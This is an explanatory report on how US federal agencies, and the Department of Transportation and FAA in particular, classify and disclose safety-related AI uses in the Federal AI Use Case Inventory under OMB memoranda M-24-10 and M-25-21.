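# Transportation and safety-critical infrastructure uses in the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory

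## What agencies must list and when a use counts as affecting safety

The Federal AI Use Case Inventory is a yearly public record of how US government agencies use artificial intelligence. Each agency publishes its own list, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, combines the lists into one file. Agencies must mark the uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and only marked uses must meet a set of safeguards or stop. The mark therefore matters at agencies that direct aircraft, regulate nuclear plants or run dams, but the Department of Transportation marked none of the 66 uses it listed in 2024. Whether that is reassuring depends partly on OMB's rules for marking uses, which it changed in 2025.

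### Where the inventory comes from

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress required it by law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization law for 2023. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB director Shalanda Young issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). This memorandum, known by its number, M-24-10, instructed agencies to identify their "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses, starting with the 2024 inventory.

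Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but this did not undo what agencies had already done under it (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). M-24-10 stayed in place until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (AGORA, 2025), replaces the earlier two labels with one, "high-impact". In September 2026, Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, so newer lists may use that name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the technologies as the same by definition.

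Each entry in the inventory describes one use case, which OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The same software can therefore appear in several entries. For each use case, the agency gives a name, the responsible office, the purpose and expected benefits, the system's outputs and the stage of development. It also reports whether the use is rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. For the 2025 inventory, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies instead report whether the use is high-impact.

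Agencies must fill in the fields about testing, monitoring and independent review only for marked uses, and in 2025 only for marked uses already in full deployment. As a result, the file usually has no information about how an agency tested an unmarked tool.

### What counts as affecting safety

Young defined AI as safety-impacting if its output directly triggers an action or is "a principal basis" for a decision, and that action or decision could significantly affect safety, even if no harm has occurred yet. Safety here covers human life and well-being, the climate and environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as high-value property and classified information.

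Because a definition that general invites argument, OMB added a list of purposes that it presumed to be safety-impacting. Those that concern transport and infrastructure are:

- controlling the safety-critical functions of "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", or of dams, electrical grids, energy supply, water systems, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- moving vehicles autonomously or semi-autonomously on land, underground, at sea, in the air or in space
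- controlling the physical movements of robots in transportation settings, among others
- controlling the transport of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- designing, building or testing industrial equipment and structures whose failure would put people at significant risk

The list in M-25-21 is shorter but covers many of the same uses. It still names traffic control. It no longer names dams, grids or reactors, though they presumably fall under "critical infrastructure", which is listed. Vehicles and craft count if their movements could cause significant injury to humans, and the parenthesis that names land, sea, air and underground no longer includes space. The definition also no longer includes environmental damage.

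### "Significantly influence" and "principal basis"

The larger change concerns how much the AI has to matter to a decision before the presumption applies.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety | Output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on safety or critical infrastructure, among other things |
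| A listed purpose triggers the presumption if | the AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | the AI is a principal basis for the agency's decision or action |
| Who can lift the presumption | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| What OMB receives | A report within 30 days | The determination, if OMB requests it |

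M-24-10's definition already included the phrase "principal basis," and a chief AI officer could use it to argue that a listed use fell outside the category. In 2025, OMB moved the phrase into the presumption itself in M-25-21.

In a hypothetical case, an air traffic control center installs a model that reads radar and satellite data and shades the parts of the map where it predicts thunderstorms within the hour. The model does not propose routes. Controllers check the shading, their ordinary weather radar and pilot reports, then decide whether to send aircraft around the storms.

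Under M-24-10's definition, the model produces no action, since a person does the rerouting. The rerouting plainly bears on safety, so the issue is whether the shading is a principal basis for it. The agency could argue that the shading is only one of three inputs, but someone who had watched controllers reroute every time it appeared would argue the opposite. Settling the question would require facts about the control room that no inventory entry records. In 2024, however, the agency would have had to deal with the presumption first, because traffic control was on the list and the shading influences where aircraft go, probably significantly. The agency could still have disputed whether a storm display belongs to the "safety-critical functions" of traffic control. If that argument failed, the mark would have applied by default, and only the chief AI officer could have removed it, with a written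 risk assessment.

Under M-25-21, the default also depends on whether the model is a principal basis for the decision. If the staff responsible for the model judge that the shading is only advice, they can conclude that the use was never presumed high-impact. Having a human controller isn't supposed to settle the question, since according to AGORA's copy of M-25-21, a use can be determined high-impact with or without human oversight. But officials could easily infer that the model is not a principal basis because a controller makes the decision, and it seems likely that some do.

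Two experts criticized the phrase in interviews for FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called it "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said AI in high-stakes settings often informs a person who then acts, and it "can be really hard to tell" how far that person relied on it. She would find it easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

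Asking only whether a tool is part of a decision would be easier to answer, but it would also bring in a great many tools. Almost anything a controller or inspector consults is part of some decision, and an agency that had to run a full impact assessment on each tool would probably do the assessments badly. OMB's stated aim in M-25-21 was to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk. The older wording, "significantly influence", looks like a workable middle position, although people can argue over "significantly" as well. Both memoranda use the phrase "*a* principal basis", whereas Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) uses "*the* principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases, so the official text is somewhat broader than the way people tend to quote it.

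The government's personnel office gave another narrow reading in August 2026. It advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to fall within that category.

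### What a marked use has to satisfy

Before using safety-impacting AI under M-24-10, an agency had to complete an impact assessment weighing benefits against risks, test the system in conditions close to real use, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It then had to monitor the running system for degradation, review its risks at least once a year, and deal with new ones. The agency also had to train operators, including against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Some decisions needed additional human oversight, with a fail-safe where nobody could intervene quickly enough. The agency also had to describe the system in plain language in its public inventory.

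After the deadline of 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using any marked AI that did not comply, unless OMB had granted an extension of up to a year. Martorana (2025), writing as federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of marked uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. A fair number of uses therefore still lacked an assessment or an evaluation two weeks after the deadline, some of them under extensions.

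M-25-21 requires a similar set of minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, and human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. The assessment must include an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. Where appropriate, agencies must also give affected people a way to appeal and the public a way to give feedback. M-24-10 had required these two practices only for rights-impacting AI, but M-25-21 extended them to all high-impact uses. Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their lists around the deadline, adding detail and, in some cases, removing the high-impact label.

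Both memoranda also allow waivers. A chief AI officer may excuse a particular use from one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A waived use keeps its mark, so the public can still see that it exists and that the agency considers it risky, while a use that an official has determined not to be high-impact loses both the mark and the safeguards.

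### What stays off the public list

Agencies can leave most research out of the inventory. For 2024, they could omit research and development unless it already controlled or significantly influenced decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement to move into operations. For 2025, OMB exempted basic and applied research but told agencies to list projects meant to produce a particular application for their own use. An unchanged storm model in a government laboratory might therefore have been left out in 2024 and listed in 2025.

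AI in national security systems is exempt, as is all AI used within the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department does not list its uses individually; in 2024 it had to report only aggregate figures. OMB kept these exemptions although some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted no special treatment for defense or intelligence, and others worried that agencies might misuse the rule to shield law enforcement and immigration tools (OMB, 2024).

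Agencies may also withhold information that the law protects from disclosure. OMB does not let them withhold information just because a tool is not public-facing, or to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. For 2025, OMB also let agencies report twenty everyday kinds of use collectively, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, as long as none was high-impact.

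The inventory leaves out private companies' own uses of AI because it covers only what agencies use or have others use for them. An airline's maintenance model or a utility's grid software does not belong in it, even if a federal agency regulates the company.

### The governmentwide counts

In December 2024 agencies had listed 1,757 uses and marked 227 of them as rights- or safety-impacting, the 13 percent that Martorana reported. By January 2025 the file had grown to 2,133 uses, with 351 marked (16.5 percent). The net increase was 376 uses and 124 marks, a far higher rate of marking than in the December file, so figures for 2024 depend on the date of the file used. In the 2025 file, agencies listed 3,611 uses and marked 445 of them (12.3 percent) as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports growth of 105 percent, measured from the December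 file. FedScoop's figure of nearly 70 percent is consistent with growth from the January file.

The share of uses marked fell partly because NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, almost none of them high-impact. Most of that increase came from NASA beginning to report research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 uses marked high-impact. Readers could count safety-related uses directly from the 2024 file, but they can't from the 2025 file because "high-impact" covers both rights and safety.

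Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 matched uses that were marked in 2024, 175 kept a mark under the new label and 32 lost it. More than half of those 32 lost it because the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained a mark. The marks were fairly stable among matched uses, but the other 144 uses marked in 2024 were not matched and could have kept or lost theirs.

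The 2025 file also adds an answer for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has determined are not. Agencies gave this answer for 110 uses, about one for every four they marked high-impact. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies again cited "principal basis" as the reason. Some of those determinations are surely right, but a short written reason gives an outsider little to check. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for the agency to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

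Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed uses marked high-impact in the 2025 file lacked some of the risk information that OMB required. An agency that left a field blank may still have done the test or the review. Agencies first posted these lists in January 2026, before the April deadline for the safeguards. Friedler said that Veterans Affairs, which had published more detail in 2024, might still be taking the same care without describing it, but that the omission left her with "a lot less confidence" that it was.

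## The Department of Transportation in 2024: 66 uses, none marked as affecting safety

For 2024 the Department of Transportation listed 66 uses of AI and marked none of them as affecting safety or rights. Both figures are in the summary table dated 23 January 2025 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Five other bodies whose work involves infrastructure, spacecraft or accidents also marked nothing:

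| Agency | Relevant work | Uses listed | Uses marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Air traffic control; safety rules for rail, road and pipelines | 66 | 0 |
| Department of the Interior | Dams, among much else | 180 | 0 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Government-owned power company | 39 | 0 |
| NASA | Spacecraft and aviation research | 18 | 0 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Regulates interstate power and gas | 4 | 0 |
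| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigates transport accidents | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 309 | 0 |

Of the 41 agencies in the full table, 25 marked no uses, and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice had 269 of the government's 351 marked uses. All the other agencies together marked about 5 percent of what they listed. At that rate the Department of Transportation would have marked about three uses, so its zero isn't very unusual numerically. It is odd because the department includes the FAA, which runs the country's air traffic control, and OMB had put traffic control on its list of purposes presumed to affect safety.

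The department was also late. It is missing from the first release, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), dated 17 December, the day after submissions were due. That release also lacks three other agencies that appear in the January table (Education, Justice and the National Credit Union Administration). The four agencies' lists total 376 uses, exactly the number by which the governmentwide file grew between the two releases, and Justice's 124 marked uses equal the whole increase in marked uses. Martorana still counted 37 agencies on 15 January, which suggests that the department's entries were added only in the following week, though she may have been using the December figures.

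### What the department's tools do

Agencies list uses at every stage from planning to retirement, as FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* noted, so some of the 66 may not be working systems. Much of the reporting on the department's tools concerns its lists from before 2024. That reporting gives a fair idea of what the department was doing with AI, but a tool on an older list isn't necessarily one of the 66.

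ROMIO, the Remote Oceanic Meteorology Information Operational demonstration, is one of the better documented tools. The FAA sponsored it to give airline pilots better information about storms over the ocean. Scry AI's *AI Use Cases in Department of Transportation*, an undated summary by a software vendor, says it turns satellite, lightning and weather-model data into pictures of thunderstorm activity and cloud heights. ROMIO then sends those pictures to the cockpit. The trial began in 2018 with Delta, United and American Airlines, according to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), and airline crews had the displays in flight.

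Scry AI describes eight other uses without saying which year's list they come from. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the details, but three of the aviation projects are worth setting out because they differ so much in how close they come to a safety decision:

- One reads wind speed and direction from camera images of wind socks, for remote places that have no weather sensors.
- Another analyses radio conversations between controllers and aircraft to find delays that nobody reported, for example when a controller sent a flight on a detour.
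- A third identifies aircraft that stray from their course, as part of a program on routes around busy airports. The program is building a safety case, meaning a documented argument that a change is safe, for letting aircraft on neighboring routes fly closer together.

By 2024, the FAA had also disclosed several tools for handling text and speech. One classifies reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Another transcribes pilots' speech, and a third maps regulatory compliance.

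The rail projects mostly aim to find faults in track. In one, the Federal Railroad Administration has been developing software for data from instruments that automatically measure the shape of the track as a train runs over it. According to Railway Age's *FRA RD&T*, the software lines up measurements from several runs over the same track, picks out the peak deviations, and grades each one against maintenance and safety thresholds. The result goes to the person responsible for maintenance and regulatory compliance. Another project compares images of the track from different inspections and flags changes in parts such as fasteners and ties. The US Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Artificial Intelligence Research Highlights* presents similar work on inspecting railway components as research.

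Scry AI describes a model that uses photographs of crashed cars to estimate how abruptly each car changed speed and the direction of the force. Researchers use these estimates to study injuries, and until now crash examiners have made them partly by hand. Another model checks the mix of particle sizes in crushed stone for construction.

The road project that sounds most like traffic control belongs to Delaware. In April 2019 the Federal Highway Administration gave the state's transport department $4.9 million for an AI system that collects data from freeways, traffic signals and connected vehicles and works out responses to congestion. Delaware operates its own roads, so a system like this would normally fall outside the federal inventory, even though a federal agency helped pay for it. The same is true of much of American transport, which the federal department regulates and funds but does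 not operate. Air traffic control is the main exception.

### How the department decides

The department set out its procedure in September 2024, three months before the list was due, in a plan that Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer, prepared for OMB. As Horton (2024), in *US Department of Transportation (DOT) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, describes it, a proposed use goes through these steps:

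1. The operating administration that wants the tool, such as the FAA, enters it in an internal database and records any risk to safety or rights.
2. The chief AI officer makes a first determination before the developers get access to the department's AI laboratory.
3. If the officer finds that the use affects safety or rights, the operating administration must write a plan for meeting the minimum practices. The officer looks at the determination again before full development starts.
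4. Before the tool goes into operation, the officer makes a final determination with advice from a review committee, and both must clear the tool.
5. An operating administration that disagrees can appeal to the department's AI governance board.

After that, the department reassesses each use at least once a year, or sooner if the tool or its setting changes significantly.

The written process is careful and in places stricter than OMB required. For example, a marked use must have a non-AI alternative that staff can go back to if the tool falls out of compliance. But the chief AI officer is involved at every level, making the determinations, chairing the committee that advises on them, and serving as vice-chair of the board when it meets on AI. Appeals do reach someone more senior, because the deputy secretary chairs the board. But only operating administrations can appeal, and they have little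 reason to contest a decision to leave their tool unmarked, since a mark brings them a good deal of extra work. The plan gives air traffic controllers and airlines no formal way to argue that a tool should be marked.

Under an unusual reservation, the plan applies to the FAA and the department's inspector general only as far as it is consistent with two sections of federal law on the FAA's powers and purchasing. The FAA has long been more independent of the department than its sister agencies are. Horton does not explain who would classify an FAA tool if the plan and those powers conflicted. It is therefore least clear that the procedure applies in full to the FAA, the department's most safety-critical component.

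An FAA tool not marked as affecting safety might still have passed demanding aviation checks that were not recorded in the inventory. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that existing law lets the FAA govern AI in air traffic control and aboard aircraft. It also found gaps, including in software assurance, testing and personnel training.

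It is also unclear how much of the procedure was in use when the department compiled its 2024 list. The governance board first met in its AI role in April 2024. Much of the plan is in the future tense, and the department promised to carry it out "commensurate with available resources". The plan therefore doesn't establish whether the department had put all 66 uses through every step by December.

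### Testing the reasons for the zero

**The tools only advise people.** This explanation fits many of the known tools. For example, nobody reroutes an aircraft based on software that finds old delays in recordings. NCAR says the ROMIO displays are for pilots' "supplemental use", which comes close to saying that they are not a principal basis for any decision. But NCAR also says pilots use them to plan how to avoid storms, which is plainly a safety decision.

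Tools that only gave advice were not automatically exempt either, because the department's test followed the broader wording of M-24-10's presumption. Horton has the chief AI officer ask whether a tool's output would be a principal basis for a decision or would "significantly influence the outcomes" of the department's activities or decisions. The reference to the department's decisions may matter for ROMIO, because the person deciding is an airline pilot. An official could have reasoned that the department wasn't deciding anything. This is a guess, but the wording allows it.

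The wind-sock reader and the course-deviation project are harder to treat as merely advisory. At a remote airstrip with no weather sensors, the AI's reading may be the only wind information a pilot can get before arriving. And if the FAA allowed aircraft to fly closer together partly because software had found few deviations, an error in the software could reduce the safety margin for every flight on those routes. Whether that project needed to be marked as affecting safety depends on how much the FAA relied on the software and how much on other evidence. Leaving either tool unmarked was reasonable if it was still experimental in 2024, but that decision would need to be reconsidered as soon as someone started to rely on the tool.

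**Research is exempt.** The exemption is real, and the department built a separate track around it. Once the chief AI officer designates a use as research, it goes to the department's research office, and the department keeps it in a non-public list that Horton calls the Restricted Use Case Inventory. This probably explains why some safety-related projects are missing from the public list, but it can't directly explain why none of the 66 uses on that list were marked as affecting safety. A better argument is that some of the projects the department published were still at the research stage and didn't yet affect real operations, which would be a good reason not to mark them. This argument fits ROMIO poorly, because airlines were trying it on working flights.

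Under the department's plan, the chief AI officer, working with the review committee, "will also exclude" from the inventory uses designated as mission-sensitive, safety-sensitive, confidential or otherwise potential targets for malicious interference. The plan defines "safety-impacting" at length but does not define "safety-sensitive", and it leaves the criteria for exclusion to the governance board. On a natural reading, the two terms overlap a lot. For example, a tool that helped controllers keep aircraft apart would affect safety and may also be a target for interference. The department could therefore have removed exactly the uses that most needed to be marked as safety-impacting, in which case the public count of such uses would be zero even if the department was running some.

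Some exclusions of this kind would be proper, since the law protects certain information about transport security. OMB also let agencies report some details to it without publishing them. But OMB's general exclusions cover uses whose sharing would be inconsistent with law or governmentwide policy, and they do not list "safety-sensitive" uses as a separate category. The department's phrase looks broader than that. The power to exclude uses is documented, but not whether anyone used it in 2024 or for what. This therefore remains a suspicion, though a more serious one than the others, because if such uses were excluded, readers could learn almost nothing from the zero about the department's riskiest AI.

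The plan also leaves out AI embedded in standard commercial products. If an operating administration bought equipment with AI already in it, the department might never have listed that AI as a use.

**Someone may have left the field blank or filled it in late.** A count of marked uses doesn't show whether an official considered the question and answered "neither" or nobody answered it. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) separates six kinds of answer in its comparison of the governmentwide files, including an explicit no, a blank and "not applicable". It also cites reviews by civil society groups that found blank and inconsistent risk designations in the inventories. It is therefore reasonable to suspect blanks at any agency, but this evidence doesn't show that the Department of Transportation left any.

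Missing the deadline does little to explain why the Department of Transportation marked no uses as affecting safety, because the Department of Justice also missed it and still marked more than half of its 240 uses as affecting rights or safety. The Department of Justice (2025) explained that it had applied the presumptions and definitions in M-24-10 and would keep reassessing its uses. Its tools affect individual people's rights more obviously than the Department of Transportation's do, so the comparison doesn't show how many uses the Department of Transportation should have marked.

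The US Department of Transportation may not have compiled its list in a last-minute rush. When the government's data catalog checked the *Department of Transportation Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* in June 2025, it had last changed on 14 November 2024, a month before the deadline. Either the department finished its list early and the list took weeks to reach OMB's file, or the department sent OMB a newer list and left an older one on its own site.

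The count of zero probably has more than one cause. Most of the known tools are office aids, research projects or systems that analyze past events. An official could honestly leave nearly all of them unmarked, which explains a very low count. For the count to be exactly zero, the department would also have had to judge every borderline tool to be advisory or experimental, or keep it off the public list. The department promised in the plan to publish a summary of each determination with its justification. A summary for the wind-sock reader or the course-deviation project would be far better evidence than the count.

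### How reliable the list is

The department's 2023 list included "ChatGPT in code writing assistance" as a use by the FAA's air traffic organization, which runs air traffic control. When FedScoop asked about the entry, the FAA replied that it did not use ChatGPT in any of its systems, including air traffic systems, and that the entry was "made in error". The department then removed the entry, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*.

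The entry was strangely detailed for an error. It said the use had been in production for less than a year and included an answer about agency training. Perhaps someone had tried ChatGPT on some code and conscientiously reported it, and the FAA meant that no operational system depended on it. Or someone may have misunderstood the form. In either case, the department published a claim about AI in the air traffic organization that the FAA said was false, and corrected it only after a reporter called. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told FedScoop that his group had found many cases of models like ChatGPT writing buggy or insecure code. He said using that code without proper testing would be a particular concern if the software was safety-critical.

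Other agencies also published faulty inventories. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the inventories of civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them update theirs to include required information and make the data follow the guidance. Das and colleagues report that GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. OMB has since tightened its instructions and added many more questions, so the department's 2024 inventory may well be better than the earlier one that included ChatGPT.

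Changes to the inventory are hard to check because the department reuses a single dataset record. US Department of Transportation's *Department of Transportation Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022) first appeared in March 2022, and the same record held newer contents in February 2026. OMB keeps combined files for each year, but an entry added and deleted between two of those files may leave no official trace. The yearly files are also hard to compare because the 2024 file has no identification numbers for its entries, so Das and colleagues had to match uses across years by title and description, with a person reviewing the doubtful pairs. They recommend that agencies keep versioned records and give a reason whenever they reclassify a use.

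## Aviation and transport AI since 2025: what the later lists show

An outside tally suggests that the Department of Transportation gave the new "high-impact" label to at most one use in its 2025 list. In the following months, the department revised its files several times and posted an AI policy that leaves approval of FAA tools to the FAA. Meanwhile, the FAA went from discussing AI for air traffic management to using it.

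### The 2025 inventory

Agencies originally had until 2 December 2025 to publish their lists. The administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 because of the 43-day government shutdown, FedScoop reported. The department now has two inventory records in the government's data catalog. One is the record it has reused since 2022, and the other is a "consolidated" inventory first issued in March 2026.

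| Date in 2026 | What the department did |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Modified the older list, which covers uses up to 28 January |
| 3 March | Issued the consolidated list |
| 12 June | Modified the consolidated list |
| 2 September | Modified the older list again |
| 22 October | Modified the consolidated list, now under a new title |

The catalog gives no reasons for these changes. The October change may be mostly renaming, since Trump had ordered agencies the month before to stop writing "AI". The file is now the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), and its contact is the "Chief Data and SI Officer". The order can't explain the June change, which came earlier, when the file was still the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The department might have corrected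 an entry, changed a label or uploaded the same data again.

It isn't clear what "consolidated" means. The department may have merged the lists of its operating administrations, or the file may be a separate inventory of everyday commercial AI. OMB had agencies certify those products separately for 2025, and FedScoop found that some agencies published a second inventory for them. If the consolidated file is one of these second inventories, the older list is the right place to look for safety-related tools.

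Neither catalog record gives the number of uses in its file. The published summaries of OMB's governmentwide file don't give the Department of Transportation's total or divide its uses among aviation, rail, roads and pipelines. The department isn't among the five agencies with the most uses listed by Government Executive. The fifth, the Department of Justice, has 314, so the Department of Transportation's total must be lower. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts 79 uses under the topic "transportation" across the whole government. That count is a poor substitute for the department's total because any agency could choose the topic, the department could file a tool under "IT" instead, and agencies left the topic blank for many uses.

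AI Analytics has a table of agencies with at least one high-impact use, and the Department of Transportation isn't in it. This doesn't quite prove a second zero for the department, because the twelve agencies in the table account for only 443 of the 445 high-impact uses governmentwide. The table runs from the highest count to the lowest and ends with an agency that has one, so the two missing uses probably belong to two agencies with one each, whose rows didn't fit. In that case, the department marked one high-impact use or none.

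All of this assumes that OMB's file includes the department's entries. The 2024 file did not include them when OMB first released it. AI Analytics rebuilt its tally in August 2026 and found the same totals that agencies had reported in April, so the department's June revision either didn't change the totals or never reached OMB. Agencies also withheld the details of 24 entries, mostly citing the law or the risk of disclosure. Six of these entries belong to agencies outside the table, and the department could be one of those agencies.

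Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. The number of those uses that belong to the department would be a more useful figure, because it would include any air traffic tool that officials had considered and judged to be only advisory. The published summaries don't break the 110 down by agency.

### What changed in the procedure

The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) replaced the department's 2024 procedure in September 2025. It kept much of the earlier outline, including the right of appeal to the AI governance board. The operating administration that wants a tool first assesses whether it is high-impact and records the assessment in a database called TrUCKR. The chief data and AI officer then reviews the assessment, mainly by comparing the use with the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, before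 the project gets access to the department's development environments. If the use may be high-impact, the officer consults a committee of specialists in safety, security, privacy and civil rights before making the final determination.

Under the 2024 plan, the officer reviewed a tool's classification again before full development and once more before the tool went into operation. The 2025 plan describes one final determination, and the officer has to consult the committee about the label only when a use looks as if it might be high-impact. The first assessment therefore matters more, because if the sponsor describes a tool as advisory and the officer agrees, the safety specialists may never discuss its classification. They should still see the tool, since the committee approves every AI use before it goes into operation. But they may not examine it closely if it isn't labeled high-impact,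 because the department wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to manage the risk of most uses.

The plan is stricter about uses that do get the label. The sponsor has to upload an impact assessment and a risk-reduction plan. The system can't enter the department's production environment, TrAIN, until the officer and the committee approve both. If monitoring later shows that the system no longer meets the standards, the officer can have it suspended at once.

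The technical block on deployment is a better safeguard than a form, but it works only on software that runs in TrAIN. If a contractor hosted an air traffic system elsewhere, the department would have to rely on people following the procedure. Parts of the arrangement were also unfinished. The department wrote that automated monitoring tools would "eventually" report on performance, and its review of its AI capabilities found that it had the governance in place but lacked much of the technical capacity to carry it out.

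The 2025 plan doesn't repeat the 2024 plan's rule for keeping "safety-sensitive" uses out of the inventory. It doesn't withdraw the rule either.

### The 2026 policy and the FAA

The latest document is the *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (DOT 1351.41, 2026). Its status is uncertain because the posted copy is dated 26 August 2026 and has an image of Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's signature, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". It may be a signed order posted without the effective date filled in, or a near-final draft. Either way, it is good evidence of what the department intends, but weaker evidence of which rules bind its staff today.

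The policy partly settles who decides about the FAA's tools, which the 2024 plan left open. The chief data and AI officer approves new and high-impact uses throughout the department "except for FAA use cases", for which the officer will delegate approval in line with the FAA's own statutory powers. There are sensible reasons to delegate, since the FAA employs the people who understand air traffic systems and Congress gave it separate authority over those systems. But it also means that the agency that wants a tool approves it, unless the FAA gives the job to an office with no stake in the project, which the policy doesn't require. The officer still manages the public inventory, though it isn't clear whether the officer could mark an FAA tool as high-impact if the FAA disagreed.

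The department gives its components six months to report AI they were using before the policy, apparently because it thinks its existing records may be incomplete. If the six months start on the document's date, they end in late February 2027, more than a year after the 2025 inventory came out. An older FAA tool could therefore first appear in a later list.

Neither the policy nor the inventory covers AI that belongs to companies the department regulates or organizations it funds. But the department says that AI its own staff build or use on behalf of a state transport department should be listed.

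The policy's section on waivers lets components with a compelling business reason ask for a waiver covering a use case "to be included in the AI Use Case inventory". This could mean that a listed use may skip some of the policy's requirements, or that a component may keep a use off the list. Elsewhere the policy has security, legal and privacy officials review "AI Use Case Inventory waivers", which fits the second reading slightly better. Under that reading, a "business reason" would be a much looser ground for omitting a use than the legal protections OMB accepts.

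Another rule says the department will delete prompts and outputs from generative AI after seven days unless staff have moved them into a proper records system. This is probably harmless for office work. But if a safety analyst relied on a model's summary of incident reports, an investigator might want to see that summary months later, and it would still exist only if someone had recognized it as a record and saved it there within seven days.

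### What the FAA has been building

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later said that his department was using AI to look for other "hot spots" before they led to a similar accident. The FAA told Fox News that it was using machine learning and language models to scan incident reports and several other data sources for signs of risk. It was looking at airports where charted helicopter routes run close to airplane traffic, and at offshore helicopter flights in the Gulf.

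The FAA's safety staff act on the results of this work, for example by changing a helicopter route, and have time to check a finding first. The FAA described the analysis as "well underway" in 2025. *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* (Werner, June 2026) reports on models for finding places that cause more trouble than normal, which the FAA could then address with new guidance, investment or upgrades. This may be a later stage of the same effort or a separate one.

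The hot-spot project was probably under way early enough to belong in the 2025 inventory, but neither the catalog records nor the coverage of the project mentions an entry or a label. Leaving it unlabeled would be easy to defend if analysts treat its results as leads to investigate, but harder if the FAA used it to decide which airports not to examine, because people might then never see a pattern the software missed.

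The larger project is SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories. It is meant to use information such as airline schedules to spot congestion early enough for the FAA to prevent it. In April 2026 FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said vendors had used more than 20 years of data to build "digital twins" of the national airspace, which are computer replicas for testing changes. According to FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026), the project had no funding of its own at that point, and Duffy said the agency had looked "within our couch cushions" for the money to start.

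The three participating companies were Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reported that Thales and Air Space Intelligence said human controllers would keep making the second-by-second decisions, while Palantir declined to comment. One participant said the effort wasn't focused on "safety critical functions".

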